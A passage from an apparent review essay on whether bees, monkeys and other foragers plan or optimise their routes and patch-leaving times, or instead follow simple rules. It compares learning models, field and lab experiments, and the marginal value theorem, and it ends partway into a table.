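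The 2013 paper usefully tests the model on data it was not built for. The best example is the experiment by Ohashi and colleagues with three layouts of ten flowers. The model predicts that after 65 bouts about 80% of bees will have a stable shortest route in the layout where short hops and straight flight agree, 10% where they are unrelated, and none where they conflict. The real bees also did best in the first layout and worst in the last, though only half of them succeeded in the first. The model also predicted failure on the conflict layout at a factor of 1.5, which Reynolds and colleagues associate with the field. Four years later, most of the bees that Woodgate and colleagues tracked outdoors failed on such a layout.

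The model successfully predicts that these bees sometimes fail to find the shortest route, which a model that always found it would have gotten wrong. But Reynolds and colleagues explain that these failures come from the model's initial preference for short hops. A model with the same preference and no memory of route lengths would probably produce them too, so they are not evidence that the bees have such a memory.

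The model also predicts how bees would do with more flowers. With up to ten flowers in random positions, simulated bees end the day with routes that average less than 25% longer than the shortest possible route. With 20 flowers, they rarely do well. About 98.5% of the best routes they found in a day could be shortened by swapping the order of two flowers.

### Models that never measure a route

Dubois, Pasquaretta and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that bees calculate, remember and compare the lengths of whole routes (*A model of resource partitioning between foraging bees based on learning*, 2021). Their simulated bees start with the same preference for short hops but learn after each flower. The model multiplies the probability of the link the bee just used by 1.5 if the flower has nectar or by 0.75 if it is empty, then rescales the probabilities as before. A link with a probability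 of 0.1 therefore rises to 0.14 after a reward or falls to 0.08 after an empty flower.

Under this rule, the bee mostly tries short hops because of its starting preference, then repeats the ones that led to full flowers. Flying back to a flower it has just emptied brings no reward. The bee therefore tends toward a route made of short hops that visits each flower once. In a pentagon, this is likely to be the shortest tour, although nothing in the rule directly favors short routes.

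Dubois and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each version of the model and compared them with the seven field bees. They scored routes with the measure that Buatois and colleagues later used, which gives higher scores for visiting more flowers over less distance. When simulated bees learned from rewards, whether or not they also learned from empty flowers, their scores improved about as fast as the real bees' did. Scores barely improved when the simulated bees learned only from empty flowers.

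The model's main error is that simulated bees become repetitive too quickly. The similarity between their successive routes rose about 80% more steeply than in real bees. Dubois and colleagues suggest this is partly because real bees sometimes explore and inexperienced ones often fail to find a flower, whereas the simulated bees always reach one.

This error does not show that the route-comparing model is better. Dubois and colleagues tested for a difference in trends, a stricter test than the one the route-comparing model passed. They also kept the reward factor at 1.5, although they found that it affects how repetitive the routes become. A lower factor might have fixed the error, and Reynolds and colleagues allowed themselves that kind of adjustment.

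*The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* (Le Moël, Stone and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated insect based on the wiring of the insect brain. The simulated insect uses path integration to track its position relative to the nest. When it finds food, it stores that position. It can later subtract its current position from a stored one to get the direction and distance to the food. For example, if it is 30 meters east and 10 meters north of the nest, and remembers a flower 30 meters east and 40 meters north, it should fly 30 meters north. It goes to whichever remembered flower seems closest, ignores the flowers it has already visited on that trip, and flies home when none are left.

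This is essentially the nearest-neighbor rule with a memory. In the pentagon, it gave one of the two shortest orders on 93% of completed trips. The nearest-neighbor rule often produces a tie there, so the network's rough distance estimates must usually break the tie in favor of continuing around the ring. When the simulated insect had to discover the flowers itself, it typically found the last one after 12 trips and flew a shortest route after 13.

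Le Moël and colleagues conclude that bees could improve their routes without storing or comparing the lengths of earlier ones. The pentagon results support this conclusion, but their results for the indoor conflict layout with six flowers do not. In that layout, the simulated insect flew the shortest order on under 3% of completed trips and the nearest-neighbor order on 41%, whereas real bees usually settled on a shortest order and almost never flew the nearest-neighbor order. Le Moël and colleagues suggest that real bees may also use landmarks or tend to keep flying in the same direction.

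Mailly and colleagues use a more general form of reward learning. When a bee flies from A to B, it experiences a value

$$v(A,B) = n(B)\,p_d(A,B),$$

where n(B) is the amount of nectar at B. The term p_d(A,B) falls with the square of the distance and represents how likely a bee at A would be to come across B by chance. The bee then updates the value it expects from that link:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(A,B) = \alpha\,v(A,B) + (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(A,B).$$

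The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest visit gets. To choose where to go next, the bee compares the expected values of the links available to it:

$$P(A \to B) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(A,B)}}{\sum_X e^{\beta Q(A,X)}}.$$

When β is 0, the bee chooses at random. The higher β is, the more reliably it takes the link with the highest expected value. The bee also has a short-term memory that stops it from returning to flowers it has just visited.

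For example, suppose p_d is 0.3 for a near flower and 0.1 for a far one, and a full flower counts as 1. The model starts each link at half its value for a full flower, so they start at 0.15 and 0.05. With β at 20, the bee is about seven times as likely to choose the near flower. If both flowers are always full when it arrives, the expected values rise toward 0.3 and 0.1, and the bee becomes about 55 times as likely to choose the near one. Experience with full flowers will never make the bee prefer the far one, even if going there first would shorten the whole trip.

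Mailly and colleagues compared this model with broad patterns in the studies they reviewed, but did not report fitting it to the bees in the pentagon. Both the model and the published studies show more repetition when there are fewer feeding sites and when the sites are farther apart. The simulated bees know where every flower is from the start, so the model explains little about the first bouts, when real bees are still searching. A more unusual prediction of the model is that bees should alternate between two routes if nectar takes around 25 minutes to return and they remember their visits for that long. An experiment could test this by refilling flowers slowly instead of between bouts.

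### A memory nobody has observed

The route-comparing model of Lihoreau and colleagues and the flight-by-flight model of Dubois and colleagues both reproduce much of what the bees did in the pentagon, and both get something wrong. The important difference is that the simulated bee in the first model remembers the length of its shortest route so far and compares each complete route with it, while the one in the second keeps no record of any route's length.

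Both bees try out routes by flying them rather than searching before they act, so both are cases of improvement over trials. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer also requires an objective represented inside the system, and the route-comparing bee has something close to one. If real bees compare routes too, we could reasonably say that they are trying to shorten them. If they are like the other bee, their short routes just result from preferring nearby flowers and repeating what was rewarded. Nobody has observed the memory that would settle this, and Lihoreau and colleagues call their own model hypothetical.

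Lihoreau and colleagues compare their model to the way ants find a short path to food, but an ant colony can improve its route without any ant needing to know how long each path is. Ants lay pheromone as they walk. The pheromone builds up on the short path as more ants use it and evaporates from longer ones, so the colony ends up on the short path.

Other layouts could distinguish the two bee models better than the pentagon. Bees' routes on the six-flower conflict layout are the best evidence so far that bees respond to something beyond the next hop. Reynolds and colleagues report that the route-comparing model fits those bees when the factor is below 1.5. Dubois and colleagues did not test their model on that layout. Even on that layout, a bee that kept going around in the same direction would do well without measuring anything.

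In the outdoor conflict layout, Woodgate and colleagues found that bees fixed the first few stops of their route early while still experimenting with the later ones. This result seems to support learning flight by flight, because every flower is full at the start of a bout, so every flight to a flower earns a reward, while later flights often end at flowers the bee has already emptied. The route-comparing model strengthens all the links in a good route by the same factor, so it gives less reason to expect the early stops to settle first.

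Bees could also become sensitive to the length of a whole route without storing it. Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues (2024) propose in *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* that bees use temporal-difference learning, a method from AI in which the value of a choice includes the estimated value of the situation it leads to. Over many trips, a long flight home can lower the value of the choices that led to it. A bee could then learn to pass up a short hop that makes the whole trip longer. The simulated bees of Mailly and colleagues cannot learn this, because their update counts only the nectar at the next flower.

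Lochner and colleagues have only sketched this model, but they suggest carrying a trained bee to a familiar place on its route and releasing it with its path integration reset to zero. A bee that has learned what to do from each view should continue along the route, while one that relies on a stored sequence of directions and distances should get lost. This experiment would show how bees store a route, but not whether they remember its length.

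### Do bees have a map?

None of these models gives the bee a map. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* defines what biologists call a cognitive map as requiring, at minimum, that the animal represent multiple locations in a single coordinate system and be able to work out a path between any two of them. An animal with such a map could compare routes it has never flown, which it would need to do to search before acting. Most of the evidence comes from honeybees, while the models above were built mainly for bumblebees.

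Some of the strongest evidence comes from moving bees to unexpected places. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes experiments in which researchers caught honeybees about to leave a feeder, carried them elsewhere in a dark box, and released them. The bees first flew the direction and distance that would have taken them home from the feeder. They then searched for a while before flying straight for several hundred meters, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, though they could not see either destination when they set off. *Navigation outside of the box* reports that honeybees also take shortcuts between a feeder they know and a location they have learned about from another bee's dance.

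Shortcuts between known places do not show that an animal has a map. The insect simulated by Le Moël and colleagues takes such shortcuts by subtracting one stored position from another. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) had already presented an artificial network that navigates with separate memories for path integration and individual landmarks. The displaced bees are harder to explain this way because path integration gives them the wrong direction home, so they must be getting some information from the landscape.

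In 2014, Cheeseman and colleagues tried to find out what kind of information bees use to get home. Bees use the sun as a compass and correct for its movement with an internal clock. The team anesthetized trained honeybees for six hours, which slowed or stopped the clock, making the compass wrong. If bees remember a compass direction home from each landmark, this error should send them to the wrong place. According to *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, the bees' first flights shifted to the east, but after searching they were as good at getting home as untreated bees. Cheeseman and colleagues concluded that the bees were using a map of how features on the ground relate to the hive.

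Cheung and colleagues replied the same year that the evidence for a map was still unconvincing. The experiment does count against bees using a fixed compass direction for each landmark, but they could use the landscape in other ways. If a bee can see enough on the ground to work out where it is, it may also see enough to steer home directly. It might, for example, move in whichever direction makes the view more like one it remembers from near the hive. Lochner and colleagues point out that models using remembered views can navigate in surprisingly complex ways without representing how places relate to each other. The flat horizon at the site would have made this harder, but bees could still have used features on the ground.

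An animal could also store the directions and distances of several places without fitting all of its surroundings into one coordinate system, which would be less than a full map but more than a set of separate habits. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can hold several such memories at once, keep them long-term, and use them to head home from a familiar place. This supports the kind of memory that Le Moël and colleagues assumed. Bumblebees may therefore have some of the information they would need to compare routes in advance, though having it does not show that they use it this way.

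### What is known about the brain

The network of Le Moël and colleagues is based on an earlier model of the central complex, an insect brain region that receives information about direction and speed. That model follows the connections of identified neurons and explains how an insect could keep track of the way home. The neurons that store flower positions are a newer, hypothetical part of the network. Each would hold one position in the strengths of its 16 connections.

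Bees do have neurons that might do something similar. *A projectome of the bumblebee central complex* describes a group of 15 to 20 neurons in each half of the brain that appears to be unique to bees. They link the central complex to areas that receive signals from the mushroom bodies, which are important for learning and memory. These connections make them suited to storing and recalling the direction and distance of a flower, but their function is unknown. If they do store this information, they should connect separately to each column of the path integration circuit, which more detailed wiring diagrams could test.

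There is less evidence for the memory of a shortest route. Lochner and colleagues say the route-comparing model is vague about how a bee's brain would compare total distances between bouts. Their proposal relies on feedback connections in the mushroom bodies that would let an insect compare the reward it expects with the reward it gets. Researchers have found pathways of this general kind in fruit fly larvae, but Lochner and colleagues still have to assume the particular timing and connections their proposal needs.

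There is also no direct neural evidence that insects run through routes before flying them. In mammals, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, can replay sequences of places while the animal is somewhere else. Lochner and colleagues say the likely equivalent in insects would be spontaneous activity in the mushroom bodies, which would be difficult to record and has not yet been observed.

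## Do monkeys plan their routes or follow rules of thumb?

Gallistel and Cramer (1996), in *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals*, concluded that vervets, which are small African monkeys, look at least three stops ahead when they collect food from several places. This is the best-known claim that an animal compares routes before traveling them, and primatologists have argued about it since the pair repeated it in *Nature* the following year.

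### Four vervets and a diamond of grapes

Gallistel and Cramer tested four captive vervets in an outdoor enclosure about 9 meters square. Each monkey rode around the enclosure in a holding cage while an experimenter hid grapes in some of its 25 holes. The monkey then came out and collected the grapes from memory. The vervets never remembered more than six places, whereas young chimpanzees in a similar experiment by Emil Menzel in 1973 often remembered 18.

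In the main experiment, the monkey started at one tip of a diamond, with grapes at the two side corners and the far tip. Once it reached its first grape, an experimenter put another at the starting tip. From a side corner, the monkey could continue around the edge or zigzag, crossing to the other side corner and then going to the far tip. The zigzag is shorter if the monkey stops at the far tip, because the crossing is shorter than a side of the diamond. But the far tip is opposite the start, so if the monkey goes back for the last grape, the route around the edge is shorter, at 13.63 meters compared with 15.42.

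The monkeys took the edge route on 20 of the 26 trials in which they went back to the start, and zigzagged on five of the seven in which they did not. Gallistel and Cramer reasoned that the best move from the side corner depends on where the monkey will go after its next two stops, so the monkeys must have been considering three stops at once.

In a second experiment, four grapes lay on one side of the monkey and two on the other, with the nearest grape on each side equally far away. The monkeys went first to the side with four grapes on all 43 tests. A monkey that looked only one or two grapes ahead would not reliably choose that side, because both sides have a second grape and only the larger group has a third. A monkey that only minimized its total distance would have no preference either, because a round trip is equally long in both directions.

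However, a monkey can prefer the richer side without imagining any sequence of stops. It might follow what researchers call an additive-gravity rule, in which each site attracts it less the farther away it is, and the pulls of neighboring sites add up. Suppose each grape's pull is 1 divided by its distance in meters. If each side has one grape at 3 meters and one at 4 meters, and the richer side has two more at 5 meters, the total pulls are 0.58 and 0.98, so the monkey goes to the richer side.

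### Janson's re-examination

The primatologist Charles Janson re-examined the evidence in a 2014 paper, *Death of the (Traveling) Salesman*. According to Howard and Fragaszy (2014), in *Multi‐Step Routes of Capuchin Monkeys in a Laser Pointer Traveling Salesman Task*, Janson objected that the monkeys' choice to go back in the diamond experiment did not depend on whether the start held a grape. He therefore argued that on the seven trials when they failed to go back, they were solving the four-grape problem badly, and that Gallistel and Cramer should not have counted those trials as good solutions to a three-grape problem.

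The return rates for each route support this objection. The monkeys went back to the start on 20 of the 21 trials in which they set off around the edge, but on only six of the 12 in which they took another route. The route around the edge ends about 3.4 meters from the start, while a zigzag ends at the far tip. The route may therefore have affected whether the monkeys went back, whereas the argument for planning depends on them having chosen the route according to whether they intended to go back.

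The convex-hull rule also produces the edge route, since all four points lie on the outer edge. The nearest-neighbor rule produces the zigzag. Gallistel and Cramer add that the monkeys generally zigzagged when there were more grapes beyond the far tip. Neither rule alone explains both results, which is probably the best argument for planning in these experiments, but Gallistel and Cramer do not say how many trials the zigzag result comes from.

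Janson also suggested that the monkeys were avoiding people. Teichroeb and Smeltzer explain that researchers stood near the array during the tests, so a monkey keeping its distance from them might have happened to take a short route. Repeating the trials with the researchers in different places would test this.

Janson then compared the routes of these vervets, Menzel's chimpanzees and a group of yellow-nosed monkeys with several models. On average, the animals' routes were longer than those produced by the nearest-neighbor rule. This counts against the view that they were planning efficient routes, but it does not show that they were following the rule, since an animal that plans badly or forgets where some of the food is would also travel farther.

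Summaries of Janson's conclusion differ. Howard and Fragaszy report that Janson found no evidence of multi-step planning. Garber and Dolins (2014) write in *Primate Spatial Strategies and Cognition* that Janson favored an additive-gravity rule that looks two steps ahead, with some support for three steps in a few cases. Janson (2019) writes in *Foraging Benefits of Ecological Cognition in Fruit-Eating Primates* that the evidence for multi-goal planning is weak, contradictory, and limited to two or three goals at best.

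Janson's own field experiment suggests monkeys know a lot about their options even if they don't plan far ahead. The team set up eight feeding sites, typically at least 200 meters apart, for a group of wild capuchins in Argentina. The reward at each site grew by one piece of banana every hour or two after the group's last visit, for up to 48 hours. They put the food out only when the group was within 50 meters, so the monkeys could not choose a site by sight or smell. Over 212 choices, the best predictor of where the group went next combined the site's distance, its refill rate, and the time since the last visit.

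A monkey that compares eight sites in this way before choosing one is searching before it acts, but it looks only one step ahead. In Janson's simulations, accounting for the time since the last visit usually raised hourly food intake by 30 to 35%. Planning the order of several stops may add much less, because always going to the nearest site not recently used can bring long-run intake close to the maximum.

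Wild gorillas may use a similar rule. In *How do primates decide where to feed?*, Robira, Benhamou and colleagues (2023) found that the movements of two groups were consistent with preferring the nearest of the sites that interested them most. However, the researchers had to infer afterward how much each site interested the gorillas.

### Capuchins with a laser pointer

Howard and Fragaszy looked for planning in a task that required no memory. Two adult male capuchins, Leo and Xenon, sat in a cage and used a joystick to steer a laser dot across a hallway floor. When the dot reached a piece of food, an experimenter collected the piece, and the monkey received all the food at the end of the trial.

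In the key experiment, three pieces of food lay in a row, and the dot started midway between two of them. The nearest-neighbor rule allows either of these two as the first choice. The shortest route is 2.56 meters starting with the nearby end piece and 3.46 meters starting with the middle piece. A monkey would have a reason to prefer the end piece only if it looked beyond its first choice.

The monkeys started with one of the two near pieces on 91 of 96 trials, but they chose the better one on only 50. Xenon chose the better piece on all 12 trials when it was the closest piece to his cage, and on none of the 12 when it was the farthest. In an easier task with two pieces, his own position influenced him less when one piece was at least three times as far from the dot as the other. He nearly always chose the piece closer to the dot, even if it was farther from him.

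This is good evidence that neither monkey was planning in this task, but weaker evidence about what capuchins can do. At the dot's usual speed, the better route saved less than two seconds, while monkeys typically spent 30 seconds to two minutes working the joystick in the two-piece task. Howard and Fragaszy also note that steering a dot while sitting still may be harder for a monkey than walking between feeding sites.

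Capuchins do somewhat better when a wrong choice leads to a dead end. Fragaszy and colleagues (2003) had capuchins and chimpanzees steer a cursor through mazes on a screen. Both species corrected about 40% of their errors before they reached the end of the wrong alley, which suggests they were looking at least a little way ahead of the cursor. But the six capuchins that Pan and colleagues (2011) tested on mazes were at first less likely to choose the correct path when it required a detour.

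### Wild vervets on feeding platforms

Teichroeb and colleagues studied the question in vervets again, this time in the wild at Lake Nabugabo in Uganda. They put a piece of banana on each of several platforms in a clearing and recorded the order in which a monkey visited the platforms. Monkeys often ran ahead of their group to reach the food first, so the team could analyze many trials with only one forager.

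Teichroeb began with six platforms, in a layout adapted from the indoor flower experiment. On 276 complete solo trials, the monkeys took the shortest path 40% of the time. Nearly all of these paths also fit the convex-hull rule. But from one platform, two paths tied for shortest at 26.6 meters, and only one of them fit the hull rule. The monkeys took that path on 85 trials and the other on three.

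A monkey that cared only about total distance would have no reason to prefer either path. But the more popular path began with a shorter stretch, so a monkey that compared whole routes might have chosen it to get its next piece of banana sooner.

### Short paths through the Z

Teichroeb and Smeltzer designed the Z-shaped layout so that the shortest path differed from the nearest-neighbor path wherever a monkey started. They recorded 615 complete solo trials by 17 monkeys over four weeks. The monkeys took the shortest path on 26% of trials, the nearest-neighbor path on 55%, and a path that fit the hull rule on only 1.5%. The results were similar on each monkey's first solo run, when nine of the 17 took the nearest-neighbor path and four took the shortest. On average, the monkeys did not travel shorter distances as they gained experience.

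Teichroeb and Smeltzer argue that most of the monkeys could plan but usually saved themselves the effort. Their main evidence is that monkeys used the nearest-neighbor path less, relative to the shortest path, from starting points where it was costlier. The Z has the same shape from either end, so their six starting points make three different cases:

| Where the monkey started | Extra length of the nearest-neighbor path | Trials on the nearest-neighbor path | Trials on the shortest path |
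|---|---|---|---|
| A tip of the Z | 4.55 m | 94 | 90 |
| A corner | 4.39 m | 211 | 63 |
| The middle of the diagonal | 1.67 m | 33 | 7 |

The big change is between the corners and the tips, where the extra distance differs by only 16 centimeters. That difference seems too small to have made the monkeys start planning.

A simpler explanation is that the monkeys followed the nearest-neighbor rule with a slightly inaccurate sense of distance. From a tip, the nearest platform is 3.9 meters away and the next nearest is 4 meters away. Teichroeb and Smeltzer think the monkeys probably could not tell these distances apart, and the monkeys went to the two platforms about equally often, on 111 and 113 trials. A monkey that starts with the 4-meter hop and then always goes to the nearest remaining platform will travel the shortest path through the whole Z. A monkey that couldn't tell the two distances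 apart would therefore take the shortest path from a tip about half the time, much as these monkeys did. If we count those 90 trials as fitting the rule, the rule fits 70% of all trials instead of 55%.

Excluding trials that started at the tips, there is little sign that travel distance affected the monkeys' choices. When they took one of the two paths, they took the nearest-neighbor path in 83% of trials from the diagonal and 77% from the corners. With only 40 such trials from the diagonal, this difference could easily be chance.

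The monkeys may not have been following the nearest-neighbor rule exactly, either. Four of the platforms form a straight line from corner to corner. Monkeys that started at a corner went straight along this line on 66% of trials, leaving one platform behind them. People also tend to start with a straight stretch and put off turning. Teichroeb and Smeltzer therefore propose that the monkeys take a straight route if there is one and otherwise go to the nearest food. The Z cannot distinguish this combined rule from the plain nearest-neighbor rule, because the two usually lead to the same path.

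Two monkeys did much better than the others. VP, an adult male trying to join the group, took the shortest path on 55% of 98 trials, and GR, an adult female, took it on 42% of about 30. Together they account for about two-fifths of the shortest paths taken. Teichroeb and Smeltzer suggest that both considered the whole layout before setting off, but the two monkeys' records are quite different.

VP got better with practice when starting from the tips. He mostly succeeded by choosing the 4-meter hop first. Learning this one habit could explain his improvement, because he could then complete the shortest path by going to the nearest platform each time. GR did well from early on and did not improve. When she started at a corner, she often turned back to collect the food at the tip before going up the line, which neither the nearest-neighbor rule nor a preference for straight lines would lead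 her to do.

GR's behavior is the best evidence for planning in this experiment. But a monkey could behave the same way by following a simple rule, such as collecting whatever it would otherwise leave behind. Testing GR on a new layout where that rule makes the route longer would help distinguish planning from rule-following, especially if she took the shortest path on her first attempt.

### Five species and a simulated learner

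In *Mild movement sequence repetition in five primate species*, Kumpan, Vining and colleagues (2022) combined the vervet experiments with trials on Japanese macaques and three kinds of lemur: fat-tailed dwarf lemurs, gray mouse lemurs and aye-ayes. The combined data covered 852 trials by 40 animals. For each species, they fitted a learning curve to estimate how far the animals traveled on their first trial and how quickly that distance changed over later trials. They compared the animals with simulated learners that used a version of the route-comparing bee model.

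The vervets and macaques started with efficient routes and showed no clear improvement. On the only layout that both vervets and lemurs tried, the lemurs started with much longer routes. The dwarf lemurs clearly improved, the aye-ayes probably did, and the evidence that the mouse lemurs improved was weaker. The fitted curves predict that no lemur species would match the vervets' first-trial performance within 120 trials. In the pentagon, the simulated learners needed 70 to 100 trials to reach a shortest path, while vervets often took one on their first trial.

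Kumpan and colleagues conclude that the monkeys relied on heuristics, either inborn or learned earlier, and that the lemurs probably learned by reinforcement. The results do count against the idea that the monkeys learned their routes during the experiment. But an animal that planned would also start well and stay at about the same level:

| How the animal chooses | First trial with all the food in view | Later trials |
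|---|---|---|
| Compares whole routes by length | Close to the shortest route | Little change |
| Follows a fixed rule | As good as the rule is on that layout | Little change |
| Learns by trial and error | Often poor, unless a preference for short hops helps | Shorter routes |

In the pentagon, the nearest-neighbor and hull rules can both give a shortest path, so a good start and a flat curve do not distinguish a planner from a rule follower. The Z is more useful because the nearest-neighbor path from a tip is 27% longer than the shortest. A monkey that planned for distance should have avoided this path from the beginning, and one that learned from the lengths of its routes should have come to avoid it. Most of the vervets kept taking it, and the argument that they followed a rule rests on this persistent, predictable mistake.

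Animals may also be learning even when the curve is flat. Kumpan and colleagues acknowledge that the vervets started so close to the best possible route that there may have been little improvement to detect. Averaging across animals can mask learning by an individual, such as VP. The line between learners and non-learners is also less clear than it seems. The fitted model gives an 86% probability that the macaques' routes got shorter with practice, which the team considers insufficient evidence of improvement. But the team calls the evidence for the mouse lemurs moderate, with a probability between 80 and 90%.

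First-trial performance depends on what the animal already knows. The Nabugabo vervets had eaten from platforms in the same clearing in earlier experiments, and before the first six-platform experiment they had three days to get used to the layout. The lemurs, unlike any of the monkeys, all lived in captivity. They may have improved because they became more comfortable in the test room, or started badly because they had never had to learn good rules of thumb.

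The first-trial estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. The simulated learners all behaved identically on their first trial, because none had learned anything yet, but the fitted curves put the fastest learners well behind the others at the start. These learners showed little or no improvement for a while and then suddenly settled on a short route, a pattern the smooth curve could not fit. The lemurs' curves fit better, which makes their estimates more believable but also suggests that the lemurs were not learning the way the bee model does.

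### Changing the costs and timing the choice

To test more directly whether an animal responds to the penalty for using a rule, researchers could increase that penalty while keeping the animal and task the same. Howard and Fragaszy describe a 2007 experiment in which pigeons chose routes by pecking points on a screen. Their routes were less efficient than those produced by the nearest-neighbor rule until the researchers required them to choose from the best two-thirds of possible routes. The pigeons then learned to do about as well as the rule. They clearly responded to the stricter requirement, but they did so by learning and did not need to plan.

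If a monkey responded immediately to a new drawback in its route, that would be evidence against trial and error, as it would be for a bee whose flower had been moved. But it would not prove that the monkey plans, because it may have switched from one rule of thumb to another.

Vervets seem to change rules depending on their company. *Foraging vervet monkeys optimize travel distance when alone* describes an experiment with five platforms in a pentagon, where one or two platforms held six times as much food as the others. Monkeys on their own usually visited the platforms in order of proximity, regardless of which held more food. When competitors were present, they went to the rich platforms first. Teichroeb found that rank also mattered, with high-ranking monkeys tending to head for clusters of platforms and low-ranking ones going to the nearest platform. A monkey might make these changes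 by predicting what its rivals will take, or by following one rule when alone and another in company.

Another approach is to measure how long an animal takes to choose. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* reports a test of rhesus monkeys on the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable combination of items that fits within a limit. The monkeys' choices, and the order they made them in, matched particular algorithms, and their deliberation times reflected the number of operations those algorithms required. The timing is better evidence that the monkeys searched before acting than a good final choice would be, because monkeys following a fixed habit would have no reason to take longer on problems that need more operations.

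The same method could help show whether monkeys plan their routes. A monkey at one of six platforms can visit the other five in 120 different orders, but with three platforms it can visit the other two in only two orders. To choose its first move by the nearest-neighbor rule, it compares five distances in the larger layout and two in the smaller. A monkey that compares whole routes, even with some shortcuts, should hesitate much longer before its first move when there are more platforms, while one that just picks the nearest platform should hesitate only slightly longer.

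## Must a forager calculate the best time to leave a patch?

A bird eating berries from a bush finds them more slowly as it strips the bush, and eventually it would do better to fly to another. Deciding when to leave is simpler than choosing a route, because the bird only has to choose how long to stay. Researchers can work out the best length of stay and compare it with how long the bird actually stays.

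Biologists call the bush a patch, meaning any cluster of food that runs down as an animal feeds there. In 1976 Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, which gives the best time to leave. Let g(t) be the food an animal gains in t minutes in a patch, and let T be the time it takes to travel to the next one. Each round of one trip and one patch takes t + T minutes, so the animal's long-run rate of gain is

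$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t+T}.$$

The rate is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when

$$g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t+T}.$$

The left side is how fast the animal is gaining food when it leaves. The right side is its average rate over the whole round, including travel. Staying raises the average as long as the next minute in the patch brings in more than the average, and lowers it after that. If patches differ in quality, the animal should leave each one when its intake rate falls to what Charnov called the "average capture rate for the habitat" (quoted in Dunning, *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*).

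For example, suppose every patch holds 10 units of food and the bird finds half of them in the first 4 minutes, following the curve g(t) = 10t/(t + 4). Its long-run rate is then

$$R(t) = \frac{10t}{(t+4)(t+T)} = \frac{10}{t + 4T/t + 4 + T}.$$

Only t + 4T/t depends on the length of the stay, and it is smallest when t is the square root of 4T. If trips take 9 minutes, the bird should stay for 6. It then gains 6 units in a 15-minute round, or 0.4 per minute, which is also its rate of gain when it leaves. If trips take 25 minutes, it should stay for 10 minutes.

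To calculate the best time to leave, the bird would need to know how good the patches are and how long it takes to reach them. In *Time allocation strategies in insect parasitoids*, Wajnberg (2006) considers it unlikely that animals in nature have such complete information. The theorem also leaves out predators and competitors, and Zeraati, Poo and Dayan (2025) point out that it leaves out the way patches refill.

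### Large errors can cost very little

Suppose the bird always stays for 6 minutes, even where trips take 25. It leaves 4 minutes too early every time, but it still gets about 95% of the food it could get:

| Length of stay (25-minute trips) | Food per minute | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.172 | 84% |
| 6 minutes | 0.194 | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 0.204 | 100% |
| 14 minutes | 0.199 | 98% |
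| 20 minutes | 0.185 | 91% |

Any stay between a little over 6 minutes and about 16 and a half earns at least 95% of the maximum. A researcher who measured only food intake would therefore find it hard to tell a bird that calculates the best stay from one with a fixed habit. Measuring the length of the stay distinguishes them much better. When trips lengthen from 9 minutes to 25, a bird that follows the theorem should stay for 10 minutes instead of 6, while a bird with a fixed habit will stay as long as before.

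### Most animals stay too long

In a classic 1977 test, Cowie let great tits forage in an aviary among several patches that started with equal amounts of food, and varied the time and effort needed to travel between them. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) reports that the length of the birds' stays varied a lot. Some were shorter than the theorem predicts, but more were longer.

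Nonacs found the same pattern across 26 studies. The animals matched the prediction in only three. They usually stayed too long in 19, usually left too early in two, and did both about equally in the remaining two. In another seven studies, the behavior did not fit the theorem, but the direction of the error was unclear. If animals were equally likely to err in either direction, they would stay too long in at least 19 of the 21 studies with one-sided errors only about once in 9,000 times.

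Some of the errors were large. Bluegill sunfish that had to move between four equally good patches stayed between 4% and 157% longer than predicted, on average. Blue jays lingered in empty patches. In one experiment, great tits left rich patches too early and poor ones too late. Other animals came closer to the predictions. Guinea pigs matched them in 12 trials and stayed too long in six. Bumblebees' stays in natural patches of flowers fell within the predicted range, though individual bees varied widely.

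Animals' behavior fits the theorem's general predictions better. Nonacs notes that many studies found that animals preferred richer patches and adjusted their stays to patch quality. But these predictions are much easier to satisfy without calculating anything.

Animals may consistently stay too long because they can't time their departures precisely and leaving late is safer than leaving early. In the example with 25-minute trips, leaving 4 minutes early loses about 5% of the food, while staying 4 minutes too long loses only about 2%. If a bird always missed its intended departure time by 4 minutes, and was equally likely to be early or late, it would do best by aiming for nearly 12 minutes instead of 10. Adler and Kotar (1999), in *Departure time versus departure rate*, reach a similar conclusion about a "blundering" forager, which has the same chance of leaving at every moment. If the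 environment is good enough, this forager stays longer on average than one that can leave at the ideal time. Imprecise timing could explain modest overstaying, but an error of 157% seems too large to explain this way.

Nonacs offers a different explanation, that the animals have more than food to worry about. In Nonacs's simulation, foragers chose whether to stay in a patch according to their energy reserves. Each patch had 20 hiding places, of which 12, 8 or 4 held prey at the start. A patch could also hold a predator. The forager had a 10% chance of meeting one in the first time step but less than 2% by the tenth, because a forager that had survived that long was probably in a safe patch. Every move to a new patch carried a 5% chance of death. The best strategy was to stay longer than the theorem predicts.

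With those starting assumptions, this is hardly surprising, because moving is dangerous and patches seem safer with time. However, Nonacs found longer stays under a wide range of other conditions too. There is also some experimental support for the idea that energy reserves matter, since blue jays overstayed even more when researchers fed them beforehand. (If animals are trading food for safety, they may still be optimizing something, which makes it harder to say what would count as evidence against optimization.)

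But captive pigeons also overstayed in a laboratory with no predators. Nonacs's explanation can apply to them only if they were following a rule suited to more dangerous places.

### Three simple rules

Wajnberg describes three rules for leaving a patch that biologists proposed in the 1960s and 1970s:

- The fixed-number rule is to leave after finding a certain number of items.
- The fixed-time rule is to leave after a certain number of minutes.
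- The giving-up rule is to leave after going a certain time without finding anything.

In the example, if all patches are alike and trips take 9 minutes, the bird can achieve the best possible stay by leaving after 6 units of food, after 6 minutes, or when the units are coming 2.5 minutes apart. Researchers need a different setting to tell these rules apart, as with bees in a pentagon.

Suppose instead that half of the patches hold 20 units and half hold 10. The best policy is then to leave either kind when intake falls to 0.61 units per minute. Here is how the rules compare if the bird uses the best number, time or gap for this habitat:

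| Rule | Stay in a rich patch | Stay in a poor patch | Share of the maximum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
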